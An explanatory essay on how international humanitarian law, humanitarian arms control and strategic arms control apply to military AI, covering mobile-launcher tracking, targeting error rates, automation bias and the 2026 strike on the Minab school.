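# What humanitarian law and arms control can limit in military AI, and the case for restraints on particular capabilities

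## Military AI and the three kinds of rules that could limit it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that people once thought required a human mind, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, planning an attack or steering a drone. Several bodies of international rules apply to it, and they have different purposes. An AI system that searches for an opponent's mobile nuclear missiles, for example, can comply with the laws of war and still make war more likely.

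### The search for mobile missile launchers

Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that drive from one hiding place to another. The United States has no such trucks. On an 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed this to how Americans would react to nuclear weapons on their roads. Such trucks rely on staying hidden, because they cannot withstand a nuclear blast as a concrete silo might.

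Finding it takes several kinds of satellite, which Fetter and Sankaran (2024) describe in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Optical cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they get for about 30 per cent of hours over land, so cameras alone pose little threat. Radar works at night and through cloud. One radar mode images the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by the frequency shift in their echoes. Signals satellites can locate a radio transmitter by triangulation. A large radar fleet used to be too expensive, because military designs from 2007 came to about $1 billion for each added satellite. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each small satellite surveys ground at roughly a hundredth of the rate of the big military design, but hundreds or thousands of them could keep the Earth's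 surface under persistent watch.

Machine learning is useful at the next step because the satellites collect more data than human analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures of them are easy to find. An algorithm trained on these pictures could greatly reduce the area in which a launcher might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

Governments have worked for years on using AI to find mobile missiles. Reuters reported that the US military was spending more on secret research into AI that could help anticipate a missile launch and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere (The Japan Times, 2018). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2020), an American think tank, the United States, China and Russia all treat the hunt for mobile missiles as a model for combining AI with cyber tools and data analysis.

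Whether it would work in a war is much less clear. The hiding side can string netting over roads or build decoys, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme for a launcher that looked like an ordinary goods lorry. Fetter and Sankaran point out that armies may also avoid using all their methods of deception in peacetime, which leaves the searching side unsure whether its algorithm would cope in a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that knowing a launcher's position at one moment is of limited use if the launcher moves before the missile arrives. Analysts disagree about the inputs for calculating how many launchers would survive.

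### Deterrence and strategic stability

A government may worry about deterrence even if it is not certain that its launchers are exposed. Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by convincing it that the act would be too harmful to itself or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. While both sides have this capability, a country that strikes first would bring about its own destruction.

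Counterforce attacks target an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, instead of its cities. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a fully successful counterforce strike has been nearly impossible because the attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and because its missiles lack the speed and precision to destroy silos before the opponent launches the missiles inside. Launcher tracking would give the attacker some of the location information it lacks.

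Suppose a crisis breaks out and the owner of the trucks believes its rival can find them. If it waits, it may lose them. Horowitz describes the result as pressure to strike first, before the rival can use what it knows. Even without continuous tracking, satellites that showed crews preparing to leave their bases would give the rival a reason to attack before the trucks scattered, and the owner would know that. Each side then has a motive to attack early, even if neither wants a war.

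Strategic stability is the absence of that pressure. On Horowitz's account, two countries in a stable situation that both wish to avoid war can go through a crisis without either feeling that it must attack first. War remains possible, but only as a deliberate choice. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, gives the term a narrow sense, in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. The difference matters for AI because a fleet of drones that tempted one nuclear power to seize an island from another could destroy stability in the broad sense without affecting it in the narrow sense. Strategic risk covers both dangers, since it is the risk that a capability makes war between major powers, or its escalation to nuclear use, more likely.

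Tracking missile launchers can create strategic risk without injuring anyone. In peacetime, satellites take pictures and a computer sorts them. In wartime, a missile launcher is a military target, and no rule of war forbids an army from looking for one.

### What armed forces use AI for

Most military uses of AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and many involve no weapon at all. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats AI as a family of technologies and groups its uses under command, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and office work. *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), the report of an international commission launched by the Dutch government, gives named examples.

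Machine learning suits intelligence work because there is so much data to sift. Ukraine flies commercial drones whose software identifies enemy positions and determines their coordinates, even where GPS does not work. Researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science used Llama, a language model released by the American company Meta, to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence.

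Weapons can use the same ability to recognise targets. Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air, detects radars and destroys them by itself. It is an autonomous weapon system, which means that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the present wave of AI. Since the 1980s, more than 40 states have fitted warships with guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles automatically. The Russian V2U drone, a newer example, can target after it has lost contact with its operator. An autonomous vehicle does not always control the use of force, though. A drone may steer itself through an area where the enemy jams communications while a person still decides whether to fire.

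Commanders use decision-support systems, software that gathers information or that ranks or recommends options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a human. These systems can compare plans of attack within limits their operators set on area, time and tolerable harm to civilians. In 2025 NATO bought one, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. In cyber operations, Singapore's agencies use AI-driven analytics to scan networks, and similar techniques can strengthen attacks on other networks. AI also does routine work. The US Army uses it to predict wear on equipment, and the British defence ministry uses it to check applicants' medical records.

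The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, singles out three of these uses as concerns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI: autonomous weapons, decision support and cyber operations. It worries that decision-support systems are unreliable and that people rely on them too heavily. Mistakes in launcher tracking could cause a disaster, but a tracker that worked well might frighten a nuclear opponent more.

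### Why AI is harder to define than a mine

A treaty can describe a landmine, and officials can count and destroy the ones in a warehouse. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, instead compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. States could agree on "no gas" because everyone understood what it prohibited. "No AI" would be closer to a late-nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization," and it would have been unclear whether that pledge covered a civilian railway that carried troops.

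The meaning of "AI" also changes over time. Horowitz describes an "AI effect," in which people reserve the term for whatever computers cannot yet do. Scholars once thought that a machine able to win at chess would be intelligent, but when one won, they called it programming. A treaty that banned "AI" without saying more would be unclear for the same reason.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on specific applications may be possible. They cite a precedent from the industrial age, when states gave up bullets designed to explode inside the body but kept other exploding projectiles. A similar limit on AI would be a capability-specific restraint, which is an agreed limit on one defined military use or function rather than a ban on military AI or a set of general principles.

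Even a narrow definition can be hard to write. Fetter and Sankaran note that the satellites that could guide an attack on mobile launchers also let governments check that a rival is keeping an arms treaty, and that they make surprises less likely. A ban on the satellites would lose these benefits, while a ban on using their data for targeting would have to distinguish between two uses of the same photographs.

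### Three bodies of rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), humanitarian arms control and strategic arms control all restrain military power, but they differ on four basic points.

| | Whom it protects | What it regulates | When it applies | How states secure compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International humanitarian law** | Civilians, the wounded and prisoners; to a lesser degree, soldiers still fighting | How the parties fight, with any weapon | During armed conflict, with some duties in peacetime | Military discipline, courts, fear of reprisal |
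| **Humanitarian arms control** | The people a particular weapon would kill or maim | That weapon: its use and often its production and stockpiling | In peace and war | Public reporting and stigma, less often inspection |
| **Strategic arms control** | The rival parties, against war with each other | The number, type and placing of forces, and some conduct | Mainly in peacetime | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections, and the threat that the other side will stop complying |

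IHL, or the laws of war, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must protect. It applies to every means and method of warfare, so it covers AI without a new treaty, and the ICRC stresses that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Its rules on telling civilians from combatants and avoiding excessive harm concern the conduct of fighting, but much of what armed forces do falls outside armed conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues list border security, counter-piracy and disaster relief as examples, and warn that the same type of operation may count as armed conflict or not, depending on how intense the violence is. As for compliance, Scharre and Lamberth doubt that international disapproval restrains armies in the heat of war. They give more weight to fear of reprisal, and cite Hitler's early reluctance to bomb British cities.

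Humanitarian arms control consists of treaties that ban or restrict weapons because of the suffering they cause. Examples include the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in the same tradition. Many lawyers count these treaties as part of IHL. The distinction is still useful because an army can break the laws of war by misusing a permitted weapon such as a rifle, while a party to the landmine treaty is barred from stockpiling mines even if it never lays one. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have no formal inspections, only a duty to be open about destroying stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception because it has inspectors.

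Strategic arms control consists of agreements between rivals to limit their forces or conduct so that war, above all nuclear war, is less likely or less destructive. Most of the well-known agreements were between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scharre and Lamberth think the complicated rules in these agreements could last because only two parties had to agree and because the limits applied to peacetime forces, away from the pressures of battle. Each side could check on the other with its own satellites. Making war less likely can conflict with the humanitarian instinct to protect people. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles, which would save lives if they worked, because a country that felt safe behind them might be readier to strike first.

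The launcher case belongs with these strategic agreements. IHL offers no ground for objecting to a search for a military target, and humanitarian arms control addresses the injuries weapons cause, whereas a search itself causes none. Strategic arms control has the right purpose, but the Cold War treaties limited missiles, launchers and defences, not the software that analysts might one day use to find them.

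The United Nations Charter is separate from all three kinds of rules. It governs whether a state may resort to force, and forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. IHL applies once fighting has begun and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A government that fired first because it feared losing its launchers would have to justify doing so under the Charter, and lawyers dispute how far self-defence covers an attack that has not yet happened. The photographs and the algorithm that caused the fear would not ordinarily count as force.

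Can rival powers make war between them less likely by agreeing to limit particular military uses of AI that the laws of war and humanitarian weapons treaties don't restrict? And would a country that kept to those limits be safer, given how hard it is to see what a rival's software does?

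## What the law of war requires when armies use AI

*Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) reports no significant opposition to the idea that existing international law covers military AI. Most of the IHL rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, China, Britain and France are parties, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. Many of the Protocol's rules still bind those six states as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as legal duties.

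### Distinction, and what to do in doubt

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 American strike on an Iranian school, stresses those last words because the attacker has to judge what a building is now, not what it was ten years ago. A person's protection depends on behaviour as well as status. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

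Software can help people distinguish military targets from civilians, and it does so best when the target looks military in any setting, as a tank does. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep, and a camera may not capture what tells them apart. Yang expects AI systems to have difficulty identifying people who have surrendered and civilians who temporarily join the fighting.

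In case of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a place such as a house or school is not in military use. It does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment. Targeting software often produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which analysts will treat a person as a possible target. Whoever sets that threshold, even an engineer, is making a legal decision about how much doubt the army will tolerate.

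### What an error rate means in law

Suppose 100,000 people live in a city and 1,000 of them are fighters. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. Of the 1,890 people flagged, about 48 per cent are fighters, so most are civilians.

The same program classifies 98.9 per cent of the city correctly, because it does not flag 98,010 of the civilians, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. The list is bad because fighters are rare in the city. In a barracks with 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilian workers, the program would flag 900 fighters and only 10 civilians. An army therefore needs to know where it will use a program before it can judge whether the program is good enough for an attack.

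IHL does not require an attacker to be certain of a target, but it also sets no level of confidence, such as 90 or 95 per cent, that makes a strike lawful. The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and what else the commander could have checked. In the city, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right, so the presumption of civilian status applies and an attack based on the flag alone would be unlawful. The army could not count the 990 civilians as collateral damage, because they would be the targets themselves and the term covers only civilians harmed incidentally by an attack on something else.

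The army may still use the flag as a reason to look more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 fighters and about 10 civilians would pass both. But if it relied on the same intercepted calls, it would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes, and most of the gain could disappear. A human reviewer who sees only the program's input data has the same weakness.

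In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a similar list from Israel's war in Gaza. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, he reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. They also said that after the army checked a sample and found about 90 per cent of the marks correct, officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists, and described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence, with analysts examining every target. If the 90 per cent figure is right, Lavender was much more accurate than the system in the imaginary city, but about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would still have been wrongly marked, and checking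 a sample gives an estimate of their number without identifying them.

### Proportionality

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. The commander has to make this comparison in good faith before the attack. Whether the attack is lawful depends on the harm and the gain that the commander could expect at that point, not on the actual outcome.

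Software is useful for estimating the harm to civilians. Armies have long used formulas to predict how far a blast will reach, and AI can add an estimate of how many people are in a building at a given hour. The military advantage is harder to estimate, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy does next. The law also gives no formula for weighing that value against civilian lives.

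The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of Mark Klamberg, a law professor at Stockholm University, who believes that programmers could reduce distinction and proportionality to a formula, provided that people keep reassessing it. Yang thinks that weighing lethal force against military advantage may be too complex for an autonomous system. Specifying who sets the weights in the formula resolves part of this disagreement. A commander who sets them for one attack, in a known place and over a short time, has made the judgement in advance. A warship's crew does something like this when it switches on its automatic anti-missile gun over open sea, where there are few civilians to hit.

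If an army gives civilian harm and military advantage the same weights throughout a campaign, it in effect sets a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each type of target. Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied having such a policy and said it assessed each strike individually. A fixed allowance would be hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, since killing a particular junior militant might bring almost no military advantage.

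The Protocol places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not explicitly say that a human must weigh every strike. The ICRC holds that because humans are legally responsible, AI should support their decisions and not replace them. This is a sound reading of who carries the duty, but it leaves open how specific a person's decision has to be. Diplomats and lawyers debate that question in terms of "meaningful human control", a standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop when a machine applies force.

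### Precautions in attack

The rules on precautions give the most guidance on how to use AI, because they regulate the work that leads up to an attack. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, a duty that Just Security describes as applying throughout planning and execution.

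For an autonomous weapon system, most of these precautions have to come before launch. The options Yang lists are limits on how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the explosive it carries, a communication link that lets a person override it, and early warnings to civilians where possible. With a decision-support system, a person still has to verify the target before the strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and to help choose the weapons for attacking them, so the software informed two choices that Article 57 regulates.

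"Feasible" means practicable with the time and resources at hand. An AI program might take seconds to compare satellite images that would take an analyst an afternoon, so an army has less excuse for skipping the comparison. But software that produces targets faster than people can review them leaves less time to check each one. A commander who opens a war on a date his own side chose, against buildings that cannot move, has a much weaker claim that there was no time to check than a commander under fire who may have only seconds to decide.

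### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States outside the Protocol have no such treaty duty, and lawyers dispute whether customary international law imposes the same requirement. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed.

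The article lets each state decide how to conduct the review. Yang calls the review a duty of conduct and lists questions that remain open for AI. Lawyers disagree on whether a state must review only the prototype or also later versions, and on whether the review covers the software and its training data. These questions hardly arise for a rifle, but a drone's recognition software may change every few weeks, and an update that makes it better at recognising tanks could make it worse at recognising ambulances.

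It is also uncertain whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Maven does not fire weapons, but an army that uses it to build target lists has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them, so outsiders rarely learn whether a review took place. Software can help reviewers by running thousands of simulated attacks, but officials still have to decide which conditions to simulate and whether the results are good enough. Even a careful review examines a system only in its expected use, so it cannot establish whether the intelligence that analysts enter on a particular day is reliable.

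### The strike on the school at Minab

Intelligence of that kind had terrible consequences on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The building had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security says it gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

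The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the evidence points strongly to the United States. Munitions experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use, and a preliminary American military inquiry reportedly found that US forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, nine months later, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

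Press accounts based on unnamed officials agree on much of what went wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". A former official told the Associated Press that cuts at the Pentagon had also stopped work on updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

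Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who also blamed people. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises an account with a different emphasis, which officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg in September. Staff had entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

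These accounts can be reconciled if the software worked as designed but people relied on it for a check it did not perform. The role of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic that was used with Maven, is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

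The law can be applied without settling that dispute. The school was a civilian object, so a strike aimed at it was on its face a breach of the principle of distinction. The United States accepts a defence of reasonable, good-faith belief, but whether a belief was reasonable depends on how well the attackers verified the target. The case against them on this point is strong, because the building was fixed, commercial satellite images showed its conversion, and the data were many years old. Just Security says this is difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and treats the failure to verify as a separate breach.

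The same outdated record would have distorted the proportionality assessment, because an officer who believed that the building was an unoccupied military facility would have expected few civilian deaths. It would also have hidden any reason for doubt, so the presumption that a school is civilian would not have been applied. Just Security describes three missiles in succession, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children, although the Associated Press could not verify the number of missiles. If several did strike, investigators need to establish whether anyone could have stopped the later ones, as the duty to call off an attack may have required.

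As the defender, Iran also had a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, and this school shared a walled compound with a military base. A breach by Iran would not have released the attacker from its own obligations.

### How far people defer to a machine

Human verification is a weak safeguard if the person simply accepts the machine's recommendation, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its mark and said which it was. A robot gave its opinion before they settled on an answer and decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their choice in 58 per cent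 of cases in a laboratory experiment and 67 per cent in an online one. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent towards 50, the level expected from guessing.

The participants were not trained targeting officers, and the task was deliberately ambiguous, so these percentages do not apply to a military headquarters. But the experiment does show that people may defer to advice that contains no information, even when they know that lives are at stake in the simulation.

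Deference also varies with what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice they could accept or ignore. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead officers to rely too much on a system if it gave them confidence in it without teaching them where it fails.

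Real cases are less controlled but more realistic. Torpey describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that falsely identified a Chinese-flagged ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. In the Minab strike, by contrast, commanders reportedly bypassed automatic warnings. If both reports about the strike are right, people trusted software that sped them up but disregarded software that would have slowed them down. Automation bias alone does not explain that pattern, but pressure to strike quickly would.

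American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for additional confirmation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that such short review times make it harder to ensure meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that armies should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. The Americans seem to have formally met that standard, since people approved the strike on the school. A requirement for human approval would therefore not have been enough to prevent it.

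### The case that AI can improve compliance

Armies made the same kinds of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed human error under pressure. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

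Software could challenge some of them. A program could compare each proposed target with public maps and recent satellite images, flag a playground or a new wall, and check the 900th target as thoroughly as the first. The Minab school would have been an easy case because so much of the evidence was public. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said these features have already caught anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

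If engineers could add such a check within months, it was probably feasible before the war. Lewis argues that militaries lack tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. There is therefore a strong case that AI can help armies comply with the law, but a weaker case that armies will buy software for that purpose. The case is also strongest for programs that look for reasons not to strike, because their mistakes usually delay an attack, whereas a mistake by a program that proposes targets can kill people. However, officers may come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is lawful.

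Lewis adds that armies have to assess the results of operations that involve AI, or they cannot tell whether their tools are helping. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to Cohen. One US official said that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

### Who is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that machines which learn and act for themselves would leave nobody to blame for some atrocities. The programmer did not choose the act and may have warned that the system could err, the commander could not predict or control the act, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Critics of military AI call this the responsibility gap. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for wrongful deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons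 would be unethical.

Despite this gap, a state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for their breaches of IHL, whatever equipment they used. Yang adds that a state can be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon without adequate testing or review. States discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, have adopted the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

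Individual criminal guilt is a harder question, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Yang notes that international courts have used different standards. The International Criminal Court has generally required intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. In some cases, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that a person knew of a risk and went ahead regardless. An officer who bombed everyone on the list in the imaginary city would be guilty under either standard, because he would know that half the people on it were civilians. If the list were 95 per cent correct, he would know of only a small risk in any single strike, and his guilt could depend on which standard the court used.

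This disagreement has already arisen over Minab. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The attackers may still not have known it was a school, and Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that their state of mind was "recklessness". Six months earlier, Just Security had published the view that a targeting error caused by outdated records fell well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires.

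Responsibility is also uneven along the chain of command. Commanders answer for their own orders and for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The second kind of liability requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. An operator with seconds to approve a recommendation may have too little knowledge or control to deserve much blame, so Klamberg would direct disciplinary proceedings at supervisors and others with more control over the system. Developers are further from the attack. In the Minab case, two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for the quality of the data.

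National military law can punish conduct that falls short of a war crime. American service members commit an offence if they neglect, even through carelessness, a duty they knew or should have known they had. Just Security considers this charge more realistic for Minab than a war crime charge, if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a particular person. The provision does not cover civilian officials or contractors.

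AI can therefore widen an existing gap in individual criminal responsibility. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misread what they were watching. The Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month but punished nobody. In principle, the state is still responsible in such cases, but no international court can compel the United States to answer for Minab without its consent. The State Department has rejected the UN mission's findings, which are not legally binding.

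## What the law of war does not reach

IHL applied to the strike on the Minab school because the United States was using armed force against Iran. The outdated record behind the strike had been in an American database for years without breaching any targeting rule, because those rules govern attacks. Since IHL is limited in both when it applies and what it covers, it does not reach most of what rival armed forces do to each other in peacetime.

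### Armed conflict and peacetime

According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an international armed conflict exists as soon as one state uses armed force against another, even in a minor skirmish and without a declaration of war. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) call this "first shot" formula the dominant interpretation but reject it for the targeted killing of a state's soldiers on a third state's territory.

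The threshold for armed conflict is low, but much hostile conduct stays below it. *‘Hybrid threats’, ‘grey zones’, ‘competition’, and ‘proxies’*, by ICRC legal advisers D’Cunha, Ferraro and Rodenhäuser, explains that espionage, economic pressure and election meddling do not by themselves start an armed conflict. Unless such acts form part of an existing conflict, only peacetime rules apply to them.

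A few IHL duties apply outside armed conflict, in addition to the stockpiling bans in weapons treaties. The ICRC points out that states must respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances", and that prisoners of war stay protected after the fighting ends, until they go home. None of these duties limits how closely a navy may watch a rival's submarines.

### Attacks, arsenals and the balance of power

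Even during a war, many of the targeting rules apply only to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a legal guide from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, notes that other IHL rules limit all military operations. One is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but a satellite that photographs a forest does not endanger them. Neither moving missiles towards a border nor keeping their crews ready to launch within minutes is an act of violence.

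Neither IHL nor general international law limits the size of a state's arsenal. In the 1980s the United States argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice (1986) refused to consider the point, holding that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The same principle presumably covers satellites and software, so a government that wants a legal limit on its rival's military AI would need the rival's consent.

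IHL binds both sides equally, so it takes no account of the balance between them. An attack can be lawful even if it destroys the balance between two nuclear powers.

Nobody inspects armies for compliance with the law of war the way arms control inspectors count missiles. ICRC delegates may visit prisoners of war, and a commission set up under Additional Protocol I can investigate alleged breaches if the states involved have consented. Neither has a right to examine a state's arsenal or targeting software in peacetime.

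### Tracking missile submarines in peacetime

Suppose a navy spreads sensors and uncrewed vessels across an ocean and uses AI to combine their data to track a rival's missile submarines. The tracking involves no armed conflict or violence, so IHL does not restrict it.

The law of the sea does apply, but it mostly permits tracking. Any state's ships may sail the high seas, and navies have trailed each other's submarines there for decades. Within 12 nautical miles of a coast, a foreign ship loses its right of passage if it collects information that harms the coastal state's security. Governments disagree about the zone from 12 to 200 nautical miles, where China objects to foreign military surveys and the United States insists they are lawful. A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons from the deep seabed but allows listening devices.

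A navy could therefore do most of its tracking lawfully, and the state that owns the submarines might still lose confidence in its second-strike capability. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Tracking mobile launchers on land creates the same danger.

### A conventional strike on nuclear launchers

IHL fully covers a conventional missile attack on nuclear launchers, and in most circumstances permits it, because a launcher is a military objective. An attacker that verified the target and struck it on a remote road would probably satisfy every targeting rule. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because damage to them could release dangerous forces, but its list does not include nuclear weapons.

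The proportionality rule requires an attacker to count the civilian harm it expects from a strike on missile launchers, including any contamination from a broken warhead. It is much less clear that the attacker must also count the people who would die if the launchers' owner, afraid of losing its remaining missiles, fired them. The attacker would argue that those deaths resulted from the enemy's decision.

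Destroying the launchers counts as a military advantage under the proportionality rule, and the advantage grows with the share of the enemy's nuclear force that the strike removes. Removing a large share therefore helps to justify the strike, even though it is also what makes the strike so dangerous.

### Breaking into an early-warning network

Nuclear powers use networks of satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles. If a rival's hackers enter such a network in peacetime and only copy data, they are spying, which does not start an armed conflict. If they disable the network, it is unclear whether they have started one. The ICRC reports general agreement among experts that a cyber operation starts an armed conflict if its physical effects resemble those of conventional force, but says the law is unsettled when the operation only disrupts or disables digital systems.

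Three peacetime rules might apply to the intrusion: the UN Charter's ban on force, the ban on intervention and the principle of sovereignty. Yang explains that current interpretations tie the ban on force to physical consequences, which makes it hard to apply to an attack that shuts down a power grid without breaking anything. Blinding a warning network raises the same difficulty, and copying its data falls well short of force.

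The ban on intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other may decide for itself, such as defence policy. A hidden intruder who only watches does not coerce anyone. Hackers who planted destructive code and threatened to activate it unless the victim changed its policy would be a much clearer case of coercion.

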